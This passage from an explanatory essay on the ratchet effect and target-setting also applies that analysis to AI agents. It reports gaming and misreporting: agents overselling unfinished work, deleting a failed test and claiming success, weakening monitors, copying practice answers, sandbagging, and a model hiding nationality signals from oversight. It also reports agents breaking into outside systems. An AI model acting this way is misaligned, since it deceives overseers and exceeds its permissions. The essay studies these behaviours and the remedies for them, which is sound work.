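A model may also treat the test as a game. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often approached tests as puzzles, or as simulations without real consequences in which it should play along. Some Gemini models recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. A language model trained on accounts of Soviet factories could similarly hold back because the managers in those accounts did. A test on language models should therefore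 also include a version in neutral terms, as the laboratory game with Chinese managers did.

The post draws several of its examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined refusals to help with safety research, similar to some that the UK AI Security Institute had found in earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model might have mistaken the requests for attempts to get around its safeguards. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced overly aggressive actions to excessive eagerness to finish the user's task. Neither example involves sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring low, so they don't indicate how often current models do it.

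A model that can't do a task can also look as if it is holding back. The models that Belotti and colleagues tested got every addition right but averaged 27% when counting the zeros in a table and 25% on small sudoku puzzles. Someone who assumed that a model good at arithmetic must be good at counting might suspect sandbagging. The test may also have contributed to the low scores, because it marked an answer wrong if the model needed more than a fixed amount of text to reach it.

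On 100 questions with four options each, guessing should give about 25 correct answers, so a model that gets only 5 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so a score near 25 doesn't rule out sandbagging. Another check is to add small random changes to a model's internal numbers, which Tice and colleagues (2024) found could improve the scores of sandbagging models, as *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) notes.

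### Results that look better than they are

When AI agents manipulate a result, they usually make it look better. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents helped people write software. Some came from a public collection and the rest from her organisation, Transluce. A language model judged each session against detailed criteria.

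Severe overselling, such as presenting unfinished work as complete, occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakened the review of its work without permission, occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. Differences in the models, tasks or users may explain the gap.

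These agents had no explicit performance target, so the study shows manipulation but not that a target caused it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to examine a target's effect. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a performance measure that it can satisfy by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. In one version of each scenario, the agent is told to reach the result. In the other, the prompt only states an ideal result, and the researchers see whether the agent breaks the rules of its own accord. Models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards, which makes it less likely that they broke the rules out of ignorance.

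Poor judgement can still be the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions to help an older model solve problems in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the instructions, which raised the practice score without making the older model any better. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each step whether it was at risk of doing this.

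Zhang also mentions a far more serious case, in which OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. She describes this as an attempt to cheat on the test.

None of these agents lowered a result to keep a later target low. Under a ratchet, an agent that oversold its work would make its next target harder. Inflated reports show that agents can produce records that don't match their work, as a manager does by hiding steel in the yard, but they don't test whether agents plan ahead for later targets.

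### A simulated career

Su also simulated a personal assistant that handles 3,000 tasks in a row. Under the full scheme, it has a performance review after every 100 tasks, and good reviews can bring promotion, which gives it permission to do more. The scheme also chooses a larger or smaller model for each task. Su compared it with three simpler schemes and ran each one 20 times:

| Scheme | Tasks completed successfully | False claims as a share of all claimed successes |
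|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, no bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 33.3% |
| Bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 14.8% |
| Full scheme | 81.1% | 11.5% |

The assistant in this simulation is a set of equations, not a language model. The equations set its effort at the level that maximises a payoff Su wrote, which includes how much the assistant values the future. The simulation would therefore produce the same table even if real models ignored reviews and promotions completely. It can show what follows from the theory's assumptions, but it can't confirm the theory. Su acknowledges that the results establish consistency with the theory, not effects in the real world.

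Some of the result comes directly from those assumptions. Only the full scheme adds 0.3 points to the payoff for each unit of effort, regardless of the outcome. Effort e reduces the payoff by e²/2, so this addition alone would make 0.3 the best level of effort. Average effort was 0.556 under the full scheme and almost zero under the others.

Foresight hardly mattered even inside the simulation. When Su removed the value of staying in the job, the value produced per unit of cost fell by only 0.1%, compared with 79% when Su removed the choice of model for each task. Similarly, in Su's experiment with real models, sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt after a failure raised success from 54 tasks to all 60. This is a gain in capability and doesn't require any model to respond to an incentive.

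The simulated reviews also have the opposite effect to a ratchet. Each review moves the assistant's reputation part of the way towards its latest score, much as Weitzman's rule moves a target towards the latest output. But a better reputation brings more authority and resources, so a good result improves the terms the assistant works under later. The assistant is more like Holmström's manager, who has a reputation to build, than a Soviet manager.

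## Remedies that change how the target is set

The simplest way to protect an agent from a rising target is to promise not to change the target for several years. Regulators often do this with the prices that water and electricity companies charge. A company that cuts its costs keeps the saving until the next review, when the regulator lowers the price to match.

### Fixed terms

Suppose a regulator resets a water company's price every five years to cover its latest costs, and the company has a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the company makes a change in the first year that saves $1 million a year, it keeps the saving for five years, which is worth $4.10 million at the time of the change. The same change is worth $1.90 million if made in the fourth year and $1 million in the fifth. If the price never changed, the change would be worth $10 million whenever the company made it.

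The company therefore has a reason to postpone improvements. Making the change in the third year is worth $2.71 million to the company, but waiting until the next term begins lets it keep the saving for a full five years, which is worth $2.99 million even after accounting for the delay. Customers who would have had lower prices from the sixth year must wait until the eleventh. The regulator could prevent this by letting the company keep every saving for five years from the date it begins. But the regulator would have to work out when each saving began and whether it came from a real improvement or a lucky year.

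It also matters which results the principal uses at the review. Suppose a steelworks has the same plan for five years, and the planners then use its results to set the plan for the next five. With γ at 0.9, the manager keeps the following share of the bonus on one extra tonne:

| Year of the extra tonne | Next plan is the average of all five years | Next plan is the final year's output |
|---|---|---|
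| 1 | 52% | 100% |
| 2 | 46% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 100% |
| 4 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | −269% |

If the review uses the five-year average, the incentive falls steadily as the review approaches, though even in the fifth year it is higher than the 10% that an annual plan with λ = 1 would leave. If only the final year counts, the manager has his full incentive for four years. In the fifth, an extra tonne earns one bonus but raises the plan for the next five years, so he would rather shut down the furnaces. The paper mills in Maine and the gas plant in Indiana exploited short measuring periods in much the same way.

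Hwang describes a study by Bouwens and Kroos (2011) in which retail store managers who were ahead after three quarters put in less effort in the fourth, then easily met the next year's target. This is what the theory predicts, although managers who have already secured their bonus might ease off anyway.

A longer term preserves more of the incentive. With a ten-year term, a saving made in the first year would be worth 65% of its full value, compared with 41% for a five-year term. But over ten years, the price may drift far from the company's costs. If energy becomes much more expensive, the company may need rescuing, and if its profits become very large, voters will want the regulator to step in early. A company that expects an early review will behave as if the term were shorter, even if the regulator has promised not to hold one.

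### Slower revision

A principal who wants to keep adjusting the target every period can lower the adjustment rate λ. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the effective incentive from 2% of the bonus rate to only 9%. To preserve half the bonus rate, the principal would have to lower λ to about 0.01.

The drawback of a lower λ is that the target takes longer to catch up with real changes. After a lasting change in the agent's capacity, the target moves halfway to its new level in one period if λ is 0.5, in about seven periods if λ is 0.1 and in nearly 70 if λ is 0.01. Suppose a sales district loses its largest customer, and the most a salesperson can sell falls from 100 units to 80. Even if she sells 80 units every period, her shortfalls add up to 40 units at λ = 0.5, 200 at λ = 0.1 and 2,000 at λ = 0.01. At 10 roubles a unit, the slowest rule costs her 20,000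 roubles for something she couldn't prevent, and she would probably resign long before the target reached 80.

In general, the total shortfall is the size of the change divided by λ. For a patient agent, the surviving incentive is also roughly proportional to 1/λ until λ becomes very small. A principal who doubles the incentive by revising more slowly therefore roughly doubles the total shortfall after a change. Slow revision suits stable work, where changes are small or rare.

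### Targets based on other people's results

The principal can avoid this trade-off by updating the target quickly with information the agent doesn't control. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed paying a regulated company a price that depends on the costs of identical companies. Suppose each hospital receives the average cost of treating a broken hip at all the other hospitals. A hospital that cuts its cost from $10,000 to $9,000 still receives $10,000, so it keeps the whole saving. If the others do the same, the payment falls to $9,000 and the public benefits, but no hospital has lowered its own payment by becoming more efficient. Shleifer showed that each company then chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. He noted that Medicare already paid hospitals in a similar way, at rates that depended on the patient's diagnosis.

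Setting a company's target from other companies' costs works only if the companies compete. Suppose two companies each have costs of 10, and each is paid whatever the other spends. Either could cut its costs by 4 through effort it would pay 3 to avoid. If only one does this, it gains 1 and the other loses 4. If both do, their payments fall as much as their costs, and each is worse off by the 3 it spent on effort. Both would therefore like to agree not to cut costs. A company that broke the agreement would gain 1 in the first year, then lose 3 in every later year if the other retaliated by cutting its own costs.

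Such an agreement is harder to keep among 100 companies, because one company's saving barely changes what the others receive and is hard to notice. The Texas experiment suggests that communication also matters, since groups with a shared target held back very little until their members could talk to each other.

A comparison can also be unfair to a hospital with unusually frail patients, which may spend $12,000 on a hip operation however well it is run. A payment of $10,000 would eventually close it. Shleifer's method allows for differences that the regulator can observe, such as patients' ages. If the regulator can't observe the reason for the higher cost, it may be tempted to take the hospital's past spending into account. The ratchet effect then returns, and it gets stronger as the regulator gives more weight to the hospital's own record.

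When a principal uses both an agent's past results and comparisons with others, the comparisons can make the ratchet worse. Suppose a sales manager is as uncertain about a district's potential as she is about the effect of luck on one year's sales. If the district's sales differ from what she expected, she should adjust the next target by half the difference. She may be able to use sales in other districts to estimate the luck, for instance because a recession hit them all, and so trust the district's own result more. If this removes 80% of the variance due to luck, she should carry over 83% of the difference that remains after accounting for the other districts' sales. But if she can instead use those sales to estimate this district's potential, for instance because a new product sells equally well everywhere, she has less to learn from its own result. If this removes 80% of the variance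 in potential, she should carry over only 17% of the remaining difference. Comparisons reliably protect the agent only if the principal stops using the agent's own past results.

### Reacting late

An agent also cares less about a higher target if it comes much later. In the example with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the manager kept 18% of the bonus on an extra tonne. Suppose the target instead moves at the same rate towards the output of ten periods earlier. The losses are as large as before but come ten periods later, so they are worth only 35% as much today, and the manager keeps 71% of the bonus. But with γ = 0.99, the same delay raises his share only from 2% to 11%.

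Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general method for a principal who learns about an agent over many rounds. In a Stackelberg game, the principal moves first, for example by setting a price, and the agent responds. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each round, and the principal ignores each response for D rounds. Everything the agent could gain by misleading the principal is then worth at most

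γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount now to influence the principal later. Keeping the amount below 0.1 takes a delay of 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 688 rounds if γ is 0.99. An advertising exchange gets through 688 rounds quickly, but a firm that sets monthly quotas would need 57 years. Without discounting, no delay is long enough, which fits Amin and colleagues' result on patient buyers.

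The principal must still allow for small lies. If a buyer who will give up as much as $0.10 to mislead the seller refuses a price of $0.75, the seller can conclude only that the buyer values the goods at less than $0.85. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore designed learning methods that work even when every response may be slightly misleading.

They also looked for ways to keep learning during the delay. The simplest is to run D copies of the learning program in turn, so that each copy receives the result of its last decision before making another. But each copy has to learn separately, which can multiply the principal's losses by D. It is often better to try a range of prices in a batch and revise them only when the batch is complete.

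Batches alone have the same weakness as fixed terms, because a response in the last round of one batch can change the price in the first round of the next. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by having two copies of the program take alternate batches. Results from the first batch then have no effect until the third, and the principal's losses at most double. Planners could do the same with the steelworks by using the average of one five-year term to set the plan for the term after next. The manager would then keep 71% of the bonus on an extra tonne in the first year and 56% in the last, up from 52% and 26%.

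To choose the right delay, the principal needs to know how patient the agent is. For some problems, including pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this requirement by running several copies of the method with increasingly long delays and combining the results, though this slows learning. They also suggest that a third party could withhold the agent's responses until the delay is over, which would make the principal's promise easier to believe because nobody can act on information they haven't received. The method still assumes that the agent's circumstances don't change systematically, since a principal who reacts 688 rounds late would be using very old information.

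### Keeping later targets out of AI training

Most training curricula change an AI agent's targets only between episodes, so training gives the agent no reason to keep its targets low. The agent in the simulated shop, however, gets a new quota every week within a single episode. If training credited each week's actions only with that week's reward, the agent would stop holding back sales, but it would also have no reason to order stock for next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way around this problem. Training credits each action only with its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's score for how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent orders stock because the overseer approves, without learning for itself what brings the highest reward 20 weeks later.

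Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA on problems in which an agent can use an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. This resembles the ratchet effect in that the agent influences the standard it must later meet, although here it does so by writing the tests instead of working less.

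In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of an English applicant less favourably than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this.

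The protection disappeared when the overseer's score depended on what happened next. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model make the decision and based the score on whether it was right. The model learned to pass hidden information to the copy. In the shop, the ratchet would likewise return if the overseer scored each week's work by how easily the agent met its later quotas.

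MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and it can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that contained the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring was enough for those. They did not test it on targets that rise with performance, so its use against the ratchet effect is an inference from how it works. Developers could also restore a long-run incentive by selecting whichever agent earns most over a year.

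### Paying for progress without rewarding setbacks

Developers often want to reward progress, because an agent that gets no reward until it finishes a long task may take a very long time to learn. But an agent rewarded for progress may learn to slip back and recover, like the earlier agent that alternated between 2 units and none. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that avoids this. They also traced some well-known failures to progress rewards that didn't have this form.

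The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how far the agent has come. When an action takes the agent from situation s to situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the agent's latest output and γ is 0.9. An agent that goes from 0 to 2 units receives 0.9 × 2 − 0, or 1.8. When it drops back to 0 one period later, it loses 2. Discounted by one period, that loss is 1.8, which cancels the gain. Under the one-way bonus, the same behaviour was worth 10.5.

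An agent that steadily produces 2 units also receives 1.8 in the first period, and then pays 0.2 in every later one. Those payments are worth 1.8 today, so its total is zero as well. To see why this always happens, write out the progress payments over time:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on for every later situation. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't change its starting point. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same argument for any task, as long as the potential can't grow without limit. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the agent can collect a positive reward on each step of a loop, but it can't raise its total by going round.

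The progress payments add up to the same amount whatever the agent does, so they give it no reason to produce. If the designer also pays 1 for each unit of output, steady production is worth 20 and alternating only 10.5, the same as without progress payments. The progress payments help the agent find the best behaviour sooner by giving it immediate feedback on whether it is moving in the right direction.

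*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, no other extra reward for moving between situations is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, apart from rescaling the original reward. Small departures from this scheme can break the guarantee. For example, if an episode ends after five periods, nothing cancels the last potential, so the agent receives an extra 0.59 for each unit it produces in the final period. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for turning almost any extra reward into one based on a potential, but later work found that the method could still change the best behaviour.

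The formula suits AI training because the designer chooses γ. An employer who paid people this way would have to know how patient each person was and take money back whenever that person's output fell.

### When a gamed target should change

All these remedies make it harder for the principal to act on new information, which is a drawback if that information shows the target was bad. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave its office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly missed this target faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

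By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant, but many were just filling the quota. Among people who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Activity surged in the last days of each month. Exact repeats and queries unrelated to work made up 31% of the total.

In July, after branches complained that the quota took too much time, headquarters cut it to 100. It announced this in a memo that some branches took as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, 8 switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff under the two quotas in the same month.

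The lower quota reduced usage by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26.0 of that decline, about 90%. Other queries fell by 2.7, which could easily be chance. Queries given the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5. But employees who had been submitting close to 200 queries also cut back on useful ones, while others made more of them.

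Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. This estimate is less certain than the others because it comes from only eight branches, and its standard error implies a range of about 1 to 13%. The time saved can hardly explain the whole increase. If a pointless query takes two minutes, employees gained less than an hour a month, or about half a per cent of their working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant better or avoided a month-end rush that would have interfered with selling, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

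The original quota was the same for everyone and didn't depend on past use, so it wasn't a ratchet. But the case shows what a principal could lose by promising never to change a target. If this company had committed to keeping the 200-query quota for three years, it would have kept paying people to repeat questions.

Headquarters would also have gone wrong by planning from the achieved level, because a planner who saw a cluster of employees at 200 might have concluded that the quota was realistic. Headquarters didn't examine the queries before it cut the quota, so it learned about the problem only from complaints. Complaints can also be unreliable, since employees who have seen one quota halved have a reason to protest the next, even if it is reasonable.

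Whether a revision damages trust depends largely on how it affects people who have worked honestly. Cutting the quota did not hurt an employee who had found 300 good uses for the assistant, but raising a salesperson's goal after a record month does hurt her, and her colleagues will notice. The New England grid operator's new minimum price falls in between. It stopped payments for reductions that never happened, but it also excluded any honest customer who would have cut back for less. Because millions of dollars were going to sham reductions, the change was probably justified. When the gaming is minor and a change would hurt many honest people, the principal may do better to keep its promise until the end of the term.

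A principal can reduce this conflict by saying in advance what it may change. It could call the first three months a trial, after which it might replace the measure or lower the quota for everyone, and promise that no one's results will raise their own target. It would then learn most during the trial, when it has the least information, while only slightly weakening the incentive to do well.

People also have to believe the promise. In 2026, companies were encouraging staff to use AI, and some employees responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon told employees that their token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several of them thought managers were watching the figures anyway. According to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*, Amazon later scrapped an internal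 leaderboard of AI use because people had gamed it and driven up computing costs.

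## Remedies that make it worthwhile to reveal capacity

Planners who can't work out how much a factory can produce can let its manager propose the target, as long as they pay him more for an accurate figure than for a low one. The Soviet Union began using such a bonus scheme in 1971, and Weitzman analyzed its properties in 1976.

### A target the manager proposes

The planners first give the factory a tentative target and a basic bonus for meeting it. The manager may then propose a different target, and his bonus rises with each unit he adds and falls with each unit he takes off. At the end of the year, he earns a little extra for each unit produced above his own target or pays a penalty for each unit below it.

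Suppose the tentative target is 100 and the manager knows he can make 120. He earns 0.4 for each unit by which he raises the target and 0.2 for each unit he makes beyond the target he proposed. He loses 0.6 for each unit by which he misses it. If he makes 120, he earns the following on top of the basic bonus:

| Proposed target | For raising the target | For beating or missing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
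| 100 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 110 | +4 | +2 | 6 |
| 120 | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| 130 | +12 | −6 | 6 |

If a manager understates his capacity by one unit, he loses 0.4 for the lower target and gains only 0.2 for beating it. If he overstates it by one unit, he gains 0.4 for the higher target but loses 0.6 for missing it. Whatever tentative target the planners chose, he does best by reporting accurately as long as the rate for raising the target lies between the reward rate for beating it and the penalty rate for missing it. Soviet rules required the reward rate to be at least 30% below the rate for raising the target, and the penalty rate to be at least 30% above it.

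Weitzman argued against dropping targets and simply paying for output, because planners needed to know output in advance. A machine factory that expects 120 tonnes of steel may have to stop if it receives 100, and may have no use for the extra if it receives 140. He therefore recommended basing the three rates on the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the damage done by a missing one. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set them.

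With these rates, a manager who isn't sure how much he can make will choose a target he has a 50% chance of meeting, since (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. If the planners raise the penalty to 1, the chance rises to 75%, so they get a lower but more reliable target. A manager who dislikes risk will propose an even lower one.

### How the ratchet returns

Now suppose next year's tentative target is this year's output. One more unit, promised and delivered, earns the manager 0.4 this year. It also raises next year's tentative target by one, which costs him 0.4 then, or 0.36 today if his discount factor is 0.9. He keeps 0.04, or 10% of the 0.4, as he would under the linear rule with λ = 1. If the extra unit takes effort he values at 0.1, he won't produce it.

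The manager will still propose exactly what he intends to make, because his proposal has no effect on next year's target. The planners will receive accurate forecasts of output that is too low.

If they use his proposal instead of his output as the next tentative target, they also lose the accurate forecasts. If he proposes 110 and makes 120, he earns 6 this year instead of 8. Next year's tentative target is then 110 instead of 120, so he can earn 4 by raising it. That 4 is worth 3.60 today, so he gains 1.60 overall by lying.

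The reform was supposed to prevent this by fixing the tentative targets and rates for each year at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought the long delay made the ratchet problem much less acute but didn't eliminate it. He also noted that the instructions vaguely allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. According to Grigoriadis's lecture slides, the scheme failed in practice because planners responded to a high proposal with a higher target the next time. Slides are weak evidence of how a national reform turned out, but one would expect this failure from the arithmetic.

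### Leaving the agent a share of the gain

A principal can weaken the ratchet by letting the agent keep part of each improvement for good. One way is to measure every target from the same starting point, T₀:

Tₜ₊₁ = T₀ + λ(yₜ − T₀)

Suppose the steelworks starts with a plan of 1,000 tonnes, λ is 0.5 and output rises to 1,100. The plan rises to 1,050 and stays there as long as the works makes 1,100, so the manager collects a bonus on 50 tonnes every year. Under the earlier rule, the plan would have kept rising towards 1,100 until the bonus disappeared.

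An extra tonne in a single year now raises only one later plan, as in Bojilov and colleagues' version of the rule. The manager therefore keeps 55% of the bonus if γ is 0.9, and about 50% even if γ is 0.99. Patience weakens his incentive much less than before because the principal takes back only half of the bonus.

The principal has to keep paying for this share, and the starting point grows out of date. If the ministry buys the works a second furnace and output doubles, the manager earns a bonus on 500 tonnes a year that he did nothing to produce. If the ore runs out, he loses money over a shortfall he couldn't prevent. A principal would therefore prefer to raise the plan when conditions improve and leave it alone when the manager has worked hard or had a lucky year. To do that, the principal has to know what caused a good result.

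Bol and Lill (2015), in *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, argue that some principals and agents reach an unwritten agreement in which the principal doesn't raise the target after extra effort or a temporary gain, and the agent doesn't hold back when the target rises for a good reason. They expected such agreements to last only if the principal can find out why a result was good or the two sides trust each other.

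One study used records from banks that belong to the same cooperative but have separate boards, each of which sets its own manager's targets. According to Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, boards carried about 60% of the gap between profitability and target into the next target where trust was low, and about 27% where it was high. After a 7% target and an 8% result, the next target would be 7.6% with low trust and 7.27% with high trust. Among managers who had already met their annual target, performance in the next quarter fell by 13% where trust was low and rose by 2% where it was high.

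Smaller revisions alone can't easily explain this difference. Under the linear rule with γ = 0.9, a manager keeps 16% of the incentive at an adjustment rate of 60%, and only 29% at a rate of 27%. But the 27% is an average, and a board may treat different parts of a gap differently. If lasting changes in the market account for 27% of a typical gap, and the board carries over all of that part and nothing else, extra effort doesn't raise the manager's later targets. That would fit the unwritten agreement that Bol and Lill describe.

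The direction of cause is uncertain, since a board may come to trust a manager because he keeps working after meeting his target. A good record does seem to earn some leniency elsewhere, as LSE Business Review's *Managers with a history of good results get more flexible performance targets* (2015) reports. Where this happens, a manager who holds back risks losing the reputation that protects him.

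Trust can also cover cases that a written contract would have to specify in advance.

### How other workers can protect a promise

Suppose a saleswoman's extra effort brings her company 10 a year, of which it pays her 4. The company could save the 4 once by raising her target, but if she then stopped making the effort, it would lose a profit of 6 in every later year. So even a fairly impatient company would keep a promise not to raise her target.

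This threat works because she can withdraw her effort, whereas an agent who has revealed a fact can't take it back. Once the ministry in the earlier example knows that a workshop can make a casting for 2 roubles, the workshop can only threaten to leave, and a price slightly above 2 is enough to keep it.

Ekmekci and colleagues show how other agents can provide the missing threat. In their model, a firm deals with many long-lived workers, some of whom are efficient, and can commit for only one period at a time. A few efficient workers reveal themselves in each period. Everyone sees whether the firm keeps its promises to them, and if it breaks one, the other efficient workers never reveal themselves. The firm keeps its promises because it wants to find out who else is efficient.

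Suppose the ministry deals with many workshops, each of which can make two castings a year. The first is worth 10 roubles to the ministry and the second 4. A casting costs an efficient workshop 2 roubles and an inefficient one 5, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. If the ministry doesn't know a workshop's type, it pays the workshop 5 roubles for one casting a year. An efficient workshop that hides its efficiency therefore earns 3 roubles a year, worth 30 today, and won't reveal its efficiency for less than that.

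The ministry can't pay the 30 roubles immediately, because inefficient workshops would take the money and leave. But it can order two castings a year for 10 roubles. An inefficient workshop would gain nothing from this order, while an efficient one would earn 6. Earning 6 roubles a year for six years and about 3.55 in the seventh is worth 30 today. After that, the ministry pays only 4 roubles for the two castings, which is what they cost an efficient workshop to make.

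Suppose 10 more workshops come forward each year. The ministry then owes about 336 roubles in rent this year to those that came forward earlier. It also loses 10 roubles on this year's newcomers, because it gains 4 from each instead of the 5 it gains from an unidentified workshop. It could save these 346 roubles by breaking its promises now. But if it waits a year, it will know about another 10 efficient workshops and could then gain 10 a year from each instead of 5. This is worth 450 roubles today, so waiting is better. The ministry faces the same choice next year and waits again.

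This works best when the ministry pays the rent as early as it can, because the less it still owes, the less tempted it is to avoid paying. In the full model, where workers can vary their output by any amount, the firm asks workers who have just revealed high capacity for more output than would otherwise be efficient. This higher requirement lets the firm pay them more rent immediately without attracting inefficient workers.

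The result holds only if both sides are patient and everyone sees a broken promise and reacts to it. Efficient workers also can't be too common, or the firm might do better to offer a low price and let the inefficient workers leave. Efficient workers' costs must be far enough below other workers' costs to make the information valuable. In one of Ekmekci and colleagues' examples, inefficient workers have a cost of 3 per unit. The firm can get efficient workers to reveal themselves if their cost is 2, but not if it is 2.5.

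The firm's promises are also credible only if there are always workers who have yet to reveal their capacity. With a fixed, finite group of very patient workers, the firm has no reason to keep its promises once the last worker has revealed their capacity, so that worker conceals it. The firm then has no reason to keep its promises to the second-to-last worker, who also conceals their capacity, and so on back to the first. The arrival of new workers prevents this. Frequent departures also help, because the firm gains little by exploiting a worker who will soon leave.

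Ekmekci and colleagues cite pay cuts that television actors accepted in later seasons as consistent with their model. Such cuts can have many other causes, so the mechanism remains more a theoretical possibility than an observed remedy.

### Abilities that an AI system can hide but not fake

In the ministry's case, an inefficient workshop could claim to be efficient just by accepting an order. A test can rule out this kind of lie, because an AI system that can't solve a hard problem can't pass, although one that can solve it may deliberately fail. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this difference. One of its applications is an evaluation whose result determines what a system may do later.

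Suppose a company wants an AI system to buy supplies. The right amount to spend on each order is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. The system knows the right amount but prefers to spend more, and the difference is called its bias. Its capability determines the largest order it can handle. The company can't check each order, so it sets a spending cap after testing the system. The company's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

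If the company knew that a system had a bias of $300, it would choose a cap of $700. The system would then hit the cap whenever the right amount was between $400 and $1,000, and $700 is the middle of that range. By the same reasoning, it would choose a cap of $900 for a system with a bias of $100, so a more biased system should have a tighter cap.

In the first case, a weaker system can handle orders up to $900 and has a bias of $300, while a stronger one can handle $1,000 and has a bias of $100. The company wants to cap the weaker system at $700 and the stronger one at $900. The stronger system gains nothing by failing the test, since it would get the lower cap. The weaker one would gain from the higher cap but can't pass. Both systems therefore reveal what they can do, and the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

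If the biases are swapped, so that the stronger system overspends by $300 and the weaker one by $100, the company would like to cap the stronger system at $700 and the weaker one at $900. But the stronger system would then fail the test on purpose to get the $900 cap. To prevent this, the company must never give a lower score a higher cap. Its best option is to give both systems the same cap, about $776 if they are equally common, which makes the test useless.

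This second result concerns the value of testing. The common cap is still worth having, since in this example it achieves almost four fifths of the improvement the company would get from full knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues also consider cases where systems of middling ability are the most biased. The designer then gives a range of systems the same cap but can loosen it for very capable ones that prove their ability.

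Developers' safety policies often resemble the second case, because a system that shows dangerous capabilities must meet stricter conditions before release. A high score also had unwelcome consequences in the arithmetic test with o3. A developer could remove the reason to fail by imposing the strict conditions regardless of score, but this would make harmless systems more expensive to use. Tests that a system can't deliberately fail would be better if researchers could make them reliable.

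Bergemann and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and its applications as deliberately stylised. In the evaluation model, the designer doesn't know how capable a system is but knows exactly how bias changes with capability. Real developers don't know this relationship, so they can't tell which of the two cases they face. The model also considers only upper limits on what a system does, and only systems that always know the right action.

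The designer in Bergemann and colleagues' model also commits in advance to a rule linking scores to permissions. If a developer could change the rule, it might tighten the cap after seeing a high score, and a system that expected this would again have reason to fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues leave the case of a designer who revises the rules in light of past behaviour to future work, so their model doesn't yet cover the ratchet effect.

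### What carries over to AI agents

In the second case, the company could solve its problem by rewarding the stronger system for accepting a tighter cap. The weaker system couldn't claim the reward, because it can't pass the test. But the company would need to offer something the stronger system wants, and if the reward came after the test, the system would have to believe the company's promise to deliver it.

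Unlike a worker, an AI agent cannot go to court or warn its colleagues in the ordinary way, and its developer can retrain it or restore an earlier version. Researchers also give models invented documents about what will happen to them, so a model has reason to doubt a promise it reads in a prompt.

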